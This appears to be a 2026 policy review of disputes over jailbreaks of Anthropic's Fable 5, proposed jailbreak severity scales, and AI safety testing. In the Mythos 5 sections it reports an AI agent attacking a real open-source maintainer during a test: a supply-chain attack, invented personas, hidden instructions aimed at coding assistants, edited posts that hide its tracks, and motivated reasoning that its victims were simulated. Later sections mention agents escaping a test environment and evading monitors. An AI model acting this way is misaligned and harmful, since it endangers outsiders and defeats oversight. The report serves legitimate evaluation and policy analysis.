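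张 treats this as a demand for zero jailbreaks and reports that independent security experts increasingly think that goal is unachievable. They see safeguards as a temporary defence that skilled users or future AI models will eventually get around. CNAS explains that a safeguard learns the boundary between permitted and forbidden requests from examples, and no set of examples can cover everything a user might type. Better examples therefore reduce mistakes but never eliminate them.

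The experts are probably right about zero jailbreaks, but the demands that 张 attributes to officials were more modest. A company can repair a known flaw and keep looking for others. The eventual agreement was closer to this. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on release standards, and report malicious activity, none of which requires a model that nobody can jailbreak.

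### How the dispute ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. Over two weeks, the company reviewed the report and the evidence with the government and Amazon, and gave the tasks in the report to weaker models. Many of these models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced it.

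This comparison is the best public evidence in the dispute because it tests whether the bypass gave Amazon's researchers anything they couldn't have got from other public models. Anyone who has the report can repeat it. According to Anthropic's results, an attacker would have gained nothing new from the outputs that Fable 5 produced for Amazon. But Anthropic does not report trying the method on flaws that weaker models cannot find. The comparison therefore counters the claim that Amazon had already exposed a dangerous ability, but it does not rule out that somebody else could have used the same method to reach one.

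Anthropic also trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It says the answers in the remaining cases may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. (CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gives the figure as 99.9%, which does not match Anthropic's post.) Anthropic did not publish the number of attempts or say whether they included variations on the technique. As with OpenAI's repair of GPT-5.5, success against a known attack is weak evidence that the classifier will block new ones.

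CAISI then tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic's announcement, CAISI found both "extraordinarily strong". The press and lawyers who repeat this finding add no results of their own. The closest official confirmation is a statement by Lutnick, who said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 but did not say how the safeguards performed.

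If CAISI did consider the launch safeguards extraordinarily strong, its view is hard to reconcile with the alarm that led to the order. The agencies may have judged different things. The Center for AI Safety notes that an executive order of 2 June had divided responsibility for testing models among several national security bodies instead of giving CAISI the central role. The NSA reportedly found that the safeguards could fail and CAISI reportedly found them strong, but both can be right because strong safeguards may still have a gap.

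The government lifted the restrictions in two stages. In a letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress". Anthropic could then restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026) describes them as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it came back first because only vetted users could reach it. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

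Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter contains no criteria for doing so and gives the company no right to a hearing or an appeal. The agreement got the model back online without making either side concede how serious the bypass had been, and it would help little in judging the next report.

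### The cost of the repair

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It gave no figure, although it had published one for its first jailbreak classifiers. Without one, nobody outside the company can weigh the added protection against the lost usefulness.

At launch, Fable 5 already had a larger "safety margin" than any earlier Anthropic model. Anthropic had deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless in order to miss fewer dangerous ones, and many users had complained. The margin gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a bypass that unlocks only requests within it gets nothing very harmful. A larger margin also means that people will find more bypasses that technically defeat a safeguard but do little damage.

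Moussouris had predicted that any repair would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic blocked the reported technique, but the repair did weaken the model in the way she had described. An attacker loses very little from the change if weaker models can do the same task. Opus 4.8, which takes over blocked requests, was one of the models that found the same flaws and reproduced the exploit. The repair is worthwhile mainly if the technique would also have worked on harder tasks, which Anthropic's comparison did not test.

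### The draft severity scale

During the dispute, the two sides had no agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing, its programme giving selected partners access to Mythos for defensive work. Anthropic published an early version after Fable 5 returned.

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: informational (0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) and critical (4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

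- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused. The score is lower if the attacker needs expertise to separate good answers from bad ones.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks on which the technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
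- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

The sum of the four scores determines a provisional level. Assessors can raise it if they think the calculation understates the danger, for example because the jailbreak reveals a new critical flaw in widely used software or because no quick fix exists. They cannot lower it. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated level 0.

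In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that led a model to the flaw in December 2021 would have a capability gain above zero, because Anthropic assumes no other tool could find the flaw then. The assessor would then score the other three axes and add up the scores. The same output today would have a gain of zero, so the assessor would stop there and assign level 0, even if the jailbreak were public and worked with a single prompt.

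By the same reasoning, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models would put Amazon's finding at level 0. The technique was simple and became easy to find once the press had described it, but neither fact would count. A zero is reasonable if the technique works only on easy flaws. But if an assessor looks only at the examples in a report, a technique that the reporter tried only on easy flaws will score zero before anyone has measured how broadly it works. To avoid this, the assessor would have to try the technique on harder code first.

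### CNAS's alternative

CNAS published its own four axes on 26 June, four days before Anthropic announced its proposal.

| What the assessor considers | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of the output | Capability gain, compared with available tools; zero ends the scoring | Unlocks, from minor or already available abilities to severe harm otherwise out of reach |
| Range of requests | Breadth, across hacking targets and tasks | Universality, from a single prompt to several fields |
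| Length and complexity of the task | No separate axis | Depth, from a single answer to long agentic work |
| Effort needed to use the technique | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis, but diffusion partly covers it |
| Access to the technique | Discoverability | Diffusion, meaning how many people can obtain or reproduce it |

Depth is useful for a case such as AISI's early jailbreak of Fable 5, which was unreliable on long tasks. An assessor using Anthropic's draft could account for this only indirectly, perhaps by giving a lower score for ease of weaponization. But CNAS offers no formula for combining its four axes, so two assessors could agree on every axis and still disagree about the overall risk. CNAS does propose responses, ranging from patching the jailbreak, through checking users' identity, to cutting off public access.

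The two proposals differ most in who does the assessing. CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, try it on other developers' models and judge the severity. Testing variants would help answer the question that Anthropic's comparison left open. But the plan needs staff, and both agencies reportedly said they did not have enough.

### A scale written by the company it judges

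Anthropic has an interest in the scale's final form. It had just lost its most capable public model for more than two weeks over a finding that would probably fall at the lowest level of its scale. The definition of capability gain also becomes more favourable to developers over time, because every new model or tool can raise the baseline. OpenAI benefited from the same effect when competing open models came out during its study of gpt-oss.

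The choice of axes, however, does not look self-serving. CNAS does not sell AI models, yet three of its axes closely resemble Anthropic's, and it also treats already available abilities as less severe. Amazon's involvement is somewhat reassuring because its report started the dispute, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude through their cloud services, so they are not neutral either.

The rule against lowering a level stops a company from calculating a high score and then explaining it away, but the company can still score the individual axes leniently. A zero for capability gain matters most, and a developer can influence that score by choosing which tasks and weaker models to use for the comparison. The objection is therefore more serious for the scoring than for the scale. An outside body could score the same jailbreak on the same scale and publish the results for comparison.

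For now, many reports will go to Anthropic first. When Fable 5 returned, the company opened a HackerOne programme where security researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of the model. It also promised to set up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, and to start countermeasures immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one that attackers were using to devastate power grids or banks. Anthropic promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share new safeguards for independent testing. Officials would hear about such jailbreaks from the company as well as from its competitors, but Anthropic would still decide which ones were significant.

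### What changed with Fable 5.1

In its system card for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, Anthropic reports that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. Critical is the highest of the severity scale's five levels, so the statement would still be true if testers had found a jailbreak rated high. The claim in June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak was different, because it concerned only the range of tasks a jailbreak unlocked.

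Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin than Fable 5 because the new model is better at hacking. But the company says the new model's safeguards wrongly block fewer requests than Fable 5's did at launch, though they still trigger more often than Claude Opus 5's. Anthropic also changed one of the rules at the centre of the dispute by letting every Fable 5.1 user search source code for vulnerabilities. The request that Fable 5 refused when Amazon's researchers first made it is now allowed.

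## Claude Mythos 5: same incident, different explanations

The dispute over Fable 5 was about its safeguards. Mythos 5 is the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, so its safety depends more on the model's own behavior. In July 2026, during a test by AISI, Mythos 5 attacked real people on the internet. AISI and Anthropic agreed on what the model had done and largely on how it had reasoned, but they disagreed about why later models did better in similar tests.

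### What Anthropic had claimed

Anthropic's June system card described the risk of serious harm from misaligned actions as "very low" and rated Mythos 5's behaviour roughly level with Claude Opus 4.8's, despite some reckless actions.

The card had therefore identified the right fault but underestimated it. In September, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company had never given a model a hacking exercise that had mixed signs about whether it was real and no permitted solution.

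### The incident

In late July, AISI ran seven models 122 times on two cyber ranges, asking each agent to find a protected piece of data. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the most the models could do. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had shut down every run within an hour.

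Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project unrelated to the exercise. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software it relies on. The model invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and wrote hidden instructions meant for AI coding assistants. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

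AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

AISI accepted part of the blame. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and a mistake in some prompts made the task look impossible within the rules. But in some runs an agent misbehaved despite correct instructions. The misconduct had begun on 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to catch it in real time.

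Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic first responded by calling for a conversation about "how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents". This emphasized the testing. A few days earlier, the company had disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking tests, and described them as closer to operational failures. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and 15 systems installed it.

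On 1 September, in the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the uncertainty created by the incidents. Eight days later, it withdrew the description of its own cases as operational failures and conceded that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. It added that in those cases Claude had never hidden evidence or worked with other agents. In AISI's incident, however, Mythos 5 disguised what it had done, and one agent left public messages that later agents found and used.

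### Did Mythos 5 understand that its target was real?

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated. If it had good reason to think so, the incident was mainly a failure of AISI's set-up. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's report of 23 October, tested this explanation by replaying the incident.

AISI's researchers started from a point shortly before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary, so the researchers could change the information the model had by editing that summary. They removed wording that called the maintainer a persona, then added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was live. They resumed the task 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification. Another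 AI model simulated the internet's responses, so nothing reached the outside world. Separately, the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the attack was within the rules and whether it would harm a real person.

Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and harmful when given about four clarifications, but it carried on attacking in every run even with all 16. After AISI added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in three of 25 runs.

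When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for saying no. In 90% of its answers, it cited a project file written for Claude's coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. AISI calls this motivated reasoning. Every clearly invalid argument it found supported the conclusion that let the model continue. Mythos 5 made such arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them.

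Anthropic had reached a similar view of the PyPI case, describing the model's behavior as "biased reasoning" combined with recklessness. There too, Mythos 5 kept attacking as evidence grew that it was not in a simulation, and stopped only when researchers made that evidence unambiguous. Anthropic also found that a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the PyPI attack, because the monitor accepted the model's arguments that the target was simulated.

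The two organisations agree less about where the habit came from. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that helped them finish tasks. Anthropic searched its training records and found examples of biased reasoning, but these did not become more common as training went on, which counts against AISI's hypothesis in its simplest form. AISI acknowledges that its evidence is indirect because it cannot see the training data, which also prevents it from checking Anthropic's answer.

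### How other models behaved

AISI also built 100 simulated hacking challenges to test whether the behaviour was limited to one model or one exercise. It ran eight models 3,100 times in all and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason the model gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
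| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

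At least for this kind of task, the gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that the two models behaved about equally well. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because Opus 4.8 hit its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs and might have attacked more often with a higher limit. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because it expected the attack to fail, so its zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's.

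AISI used Claude Opus 5, one of the models under test, both to simulate the challenges and to classify the results. An error in its judgment could affect every row, but it would have to be very large to account for the difference between 60% and 1%.

Anthropic's own tests also found that Mythos 5 was the worst of the models compared. In a replication of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Those two models look much worse in this test than in AISI's broad one. In AISI's replay of its own incident, they also frequently continued an attack already under way, even in conditions where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. Starting an attack and continuing one are different tests, and AISI's replay counted preparation as continuing. But the improvement from Mythos 5 to its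 successors is clearly much larger in some set-ups than in others.

### Better training or better recognition of tests?

Anthropic thinks training may explain some of the improvement. Its September assessment reported that biased reasoning had generally declined across its released models, and that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced such reasoning on a test the model had not trained on. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic's October analysis again suggested that better alignment training had contributed.

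AISI would not confidently attribute the decline to training, because the newer models were also much better at recognising that AISI was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in such a test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. Its successors did both far more often. AISI also found that models which suspected an alignment test generally did not attack.

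The two positions are compatible, since Anthropic did not claim that training was the only cause and AISI did not rule it out. But they imply different behavior in real work. If training explains the difference, the newer models should avoid attacking just as reliably when nothing suggests a test. If recognizing the test explains it, attacks should become more common as the signs of a test disappear, and Mythos 5 should attack less when researchers give it reason to suspect one.

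A model that suspects an alignment test may behave better than usual, which makes its score too favourable, but one that thinks its surroundings are simulated may behave worse because it believes its victims are imaginary, which makes its score too harsh. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the responses it received were fabricated, so AISI could not say how well its 32% result would carry over to the real internet.

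Anthropic and AISI handle this second problem differently. In Anthropic's replication, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic was therefore cautious about applying the results to real situations. AISI recommends treating such actions as important evidence of misalignment anyway. Its argument is strong because Mythos 5 had also written that real people were simulated. OpenAI has also reported signs of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real.

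AISI's existing runs allow a rough first check. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code once in 300 runs. If, for example, it voiced no suspicion of an alignment test in 100 of those runs, its rate in that group would be at most 1%, far below Mythos 5's 60%, and the training explanation would look much stronger. But those runs might also be the ones that gave it little reason to attack, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

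A better experiment would directly vary how strongly the models suspect a test. Researchers would run Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 on identical scenarios in three conditions: unaltered, with added hints of an alignment test, and with the internal signs of evaluation awareness suppressed. If Mythos 5.1 still rarely attacked in the third condition, training would be the better explanation. If its attack rate rose towards that of Mythos 5, the better explanation would be that it had recognised the tests. Suppressing part of a model's internal activity can damage its general ability, so the researchers would need a control in which they suppressed something unrelated.

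Anthropic is better placed than AISI to do this, since it already looks for evaluation awareness in its models' internal activity. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites the company's figures for the share of conversations in which that awareness shaped a model's choices: 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, which came out in November. cheema objects that Anthropic's latest system card gives almost no indication of how the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction. Without that, readers can infer from a rising percentage that they should trust the alignment results less, but not how much less.

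Anthropic could also train two copies of a model, one with the additional alignment exercises and one without. Its published result comes close to this, but the exercises may have taught the model to recognize alignment tests. The comparison would distinguish between the explanations only if Anthropic measured evaluation awareness in both copies.

### METR's inquiries

METR is looking into the incidents under two arrangements. AISI announced in August that it intended to have METR independently review the July incident, and in October it was giving METR the transcripts and relevant access. Anthropic signed a separate agreement covering its own incidents, which lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. This scope is broader than that of METR's usual reviews of risk reports, which focus on the company's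 written argument. The agreement's first term was eight weeks, and Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary.

Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, before METR had published anything, staff assembling material for METR's inquiry noticed a set of transcripts that the search had missed. These included a fourth incident, in which an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

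The eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement ended in early November, and neither inquiry appears to have published findings by early December 2026. The main public accounts of these incidents therefore still come from the organisations whose tests went wrong.

### Mythos 5.1 goes out without AISI

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 at the start of September, about five weeks after the incident, without submitting it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) describes this as the first time the company had bypassed the institute before a release. Neither side seems to have explained the decision publicly. Anthropic said only a set of US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access. The Cabinet Office said AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic".

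There are innocent explanations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident and resumed most testing only around the end of September. Anthropic had also set new requirements for outside partners who run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. But AISI still tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it that same week. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the challenges were fully simulated and posed no danger to outsiders. AISI could presumably have run the same test on Mythos 5.1.

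AISI did test Mythos 5.1 afterwards. It needed Anthropic's cooperation to run the model with its cyber classifiers off and its full reasoning visible. AISI found the single attack in 300 runs. Anthropic would therefore have had little to fear from this test, but nobody outside the company could know that on release day. The system card did report outside testing by METR, which covered automated research.

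When testing is voluntary, a government institute needs the goodwill of the companies whose models it criticises. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic was punishing AISI for its August report, and the two were sharing unredacted transcripts by October. But Anthropic had no duty to submit the model or to give a reason, so outsiders can't tell whether the company had a scheduling problem or was avoiding a critic.

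Early access might not have caught the original problem either. AISI had tested early checkpoints of Mythos 5, but the attack was not discovered until seven weeks after release, during a routine test of hacking ability. By September, AISI had a test designed for this behaviour, so it could contribute more to pre-release testing than it could in June. According to the contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's November system card for Mythos 5.2 again included a section on AISI's testing.

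## What each kind of testing adds

Anthropic and AISI both tested Mythos 5 before its release, and neither reported that it would attack real people to finish a task. AISI discovered this seven weeks later while measuring something else. When testers report no serious flaw, the model may have none, or the testers may have missed one or found one they couldn't report. The chance of each depends on who the testers are and the terms they work under.

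### Strengths and weaknesses

| | Company testing | Independent early evaluation | Open adversarial testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Everything, including training data and internal use | Whatever the developer grants, sometimes with filters off or the model's raw reasoning visible | The public product, or the weights of an open model |
| Time | Months, with pressure to release | Usually days to a few weeks | Unlimited after release, but a contest may last only a week |
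| Skill | Best knowledge of the system, but perhaps the same assumptions as its designers | Specialists in fields such as hacking, biology or deception | From beginners to some of the best attackers |
| Number of attackers | Limited staff, plus automated attacks | Small teams | Hundreds or thousands |
| Incentive to find faults | Mixed, because a flaw found late delays a product | Reputation and mission, but also a need for future access | Prize money and fame |
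| Freedom to publish | The company decides | Set by contract | Usually broad, with some legal risk |

A few skilled people with good access can do better than a crowd. AISI needed six hours to break GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards, while bounty entrants made about 100,000 attempts on safeguards similar to Fable 5's without finding a universal jailbreak. The comparison is rough because the targets differed. But in 2025, the public found a universal jailbreak of Anthropic's classifiers after invited attackers had failed to find one in an earlier version.

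Outside laboratories also bring expertise that a developer may lack. OpenAI arranged for outside groups to test GPT-5 on long autonomous work, deception, planning laboratory experiments and hacking. But only the developer can search its own training records and internal traffic, as Anthropic did after the Mythos 5 incidents.

A government body can also test as an ordinary customer would. In 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, ran covert tests of four chatbots. A covert tester gives up special access, but the company can't prepare for the test or choose which version the tester sees.

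### How much silence should reassure

Let d be the probability that a tester would find a serious flaw in a model if it existed, and r the probability that the tester would then publish it. If the flaw exists, the public hears nothing about it with probability 1 − dr. If it doesn't exist, the public is certain to hear nothing. The odds of a flaw are the chance that there is one divided by the chance that there is none, so a 50% chance means odds of 1. By Bayes' rule, hearing nothing multiplies these odds by 1 − dr.

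When several testers work independently, their factors multiply:

odds after silence = prior odds × (1 − d₁r₁) × (1 − d₂r₂) × (1 − d₃r₃)

Here is an invented example that starts from even odds.

| Tester | d | r | 1 − dr | Chance of a flaw after this silence and those above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 41% |
| Outside evaluator | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 28% |
| Public attackers | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.335 | 11% |

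The company is better than the outside evaluator at finding flaws, but its silence is weaker evidence because it would publish only half of what it found. If all three always published the flaws they found, the final chance would be about 6% instead of 11%.

The calculation assumes that each tester could in principle find any flaw. But Mythos 5 misbehaved in a kind of exercise that Anthropic's tests before release had not included. Suppose none of the three testers' tests can reveal 30% of serious flaws. The probability that they all report nothing when there is a flaw is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.129, or about 0.39, and the chance that there is a flaw after they all report nothing is about 28%. Adding more testers who miss the same flaws could never bring that chance below 23%, so a tester who tests for something new is worth more than several who repeat the usual tests well.

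A published report that testing found no problems is better evidence than silence. If the company in the example honestly reports that it looked and found nothing, the factor falls from 0.70 to 0.40, because the public no longer has to allow for the chance that it hid a finding. If people know that a review is under way, as they could with METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in early 2026, the lack of a published report is a bad sign.

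Nobody can measure d and r precisely for a real tester. Testers also share methods and read the same research, so their failures to find a flaw are not fully independent. When several testers don't report a flaw, that is weaker evidence that none exists than the formula suggests. The formula is more useful for identifying which facts about a test matter than for producing a number.

### Counting failed attacks

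Developers often report how many attacks failed. If each attack independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n attacks fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n failures and no successes, we can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. In the private bounty on Fable 5, all 2,000 submissions failed, which would give an upper bound of about 0.15%.

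The rule works for a factory that tests randomly chosen light bulbs, but attackers don't choose their attempts at random, and each attempt depends on earlier ones. Suppose those 2,000 submissions came from 20 people, each trying 100 variations on one idea. If an idea either works or doesn't, the bounty has tested 20 ideas, and the bound is about 14%. Even a correct bound would describe only the average attempt by those entrants, whereas someone who wants to misuse a model will look for the best attack and repeat it. Once a method works, it may keep working almost every time.

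In 2025, the security company Gray Swan and AISI held the largest public contest of this kind, inviting people to make AI agents break their rules, for example by leaking data or making forbidden payments. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and that more than 60,000 attempts, or about 3%, succeeded. Yet nearly all the agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 queries. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, so the attempts were not independent.

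Failed attempts to disprove a safety claim are evidence for it, and two thousand failures by skilled people with different ideas are stronger evidence than twenty. To weigh that evidence, a reader needs to know how many people took part, how many distinct methods they tried and whether they could learn from their failures.

### Time and money

Testers' chance of finding a flaw depends partly on how long they have the model. The list by miclchen, compiled partly by AI, covers only releases with a disclosed testing time, so those releases may not be typical of the industry.

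| Model and release date | Outside tester | Disclosed time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
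| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |

METR received GPT-5 four weeks before release, so it may have had the model for the 20 business days that the European code of practice considers appropriate. The other times in the table are much shorter. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long. CAISI had Opus 4.5 for a week, including at least two or three days of red-teaming.

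Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. The list doesn't show a steady decline, though, since METR had less than a week with o1-preview in 2024. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. Ten days of such access may allow much less testing than ten days of unrestricted use.

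Testing is also getting more expensive, because harder tests use more computing power and can need rare materials. EquiStamp, a company that builds evaluations, received a request for a harder version of a hacking test, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, said the responsible way to do this would be to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. One AI company suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. That would cost the evaluator less but would be considerably worse for everyone else.

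Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, attributed the short testing periods and limited access to the system being voluntary. Evaluators depend on companies for access to private models, he told Axios, so "you have to stay on their good side". METR has acknowledged the same pressure in its own work. Dependence on goodwill can therefore reduce d by limiting what evaluators may ask for, and r by making them reluctant to press a criticism.

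### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders who receive only the finished model can't examine earlier stages of its development or the company's procedures. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More time with the finished model would not have caught this incident, one of the worst of the year. Apollo Research points out that it arose much earlier in development than the final checkpoint. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, including whether its monitors cover every use and how it responds to warnings.

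METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors its internal agents. They found vulnerabilities in it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, but that it can let evaluators read this information and report their conclusions. Under the terms described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's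 offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within categories defined in advance, and it decides what falls into them.

METR's November assessment is an example of what such access can add. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate was very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

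Access to private documents also let METR check how Anthropic had described its own position. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the real figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its best estimate, but only readers of the private version could see how close that estimate was to two.

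The assessment also had limits that better access did not remove. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative and dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable. METR could not insist on an answer, though Anthropic wasn't suppressing a finding, because METR had not reached one. Bot Mutiny also notes METR's disclosure that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

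### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November, the company announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | Subject | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
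| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including cases its monitors missed | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | Whether OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and attempts to game a reward | Six weeks, unpaid; no published results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire, an interpretability company | Problems visible in a model's internal activity during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

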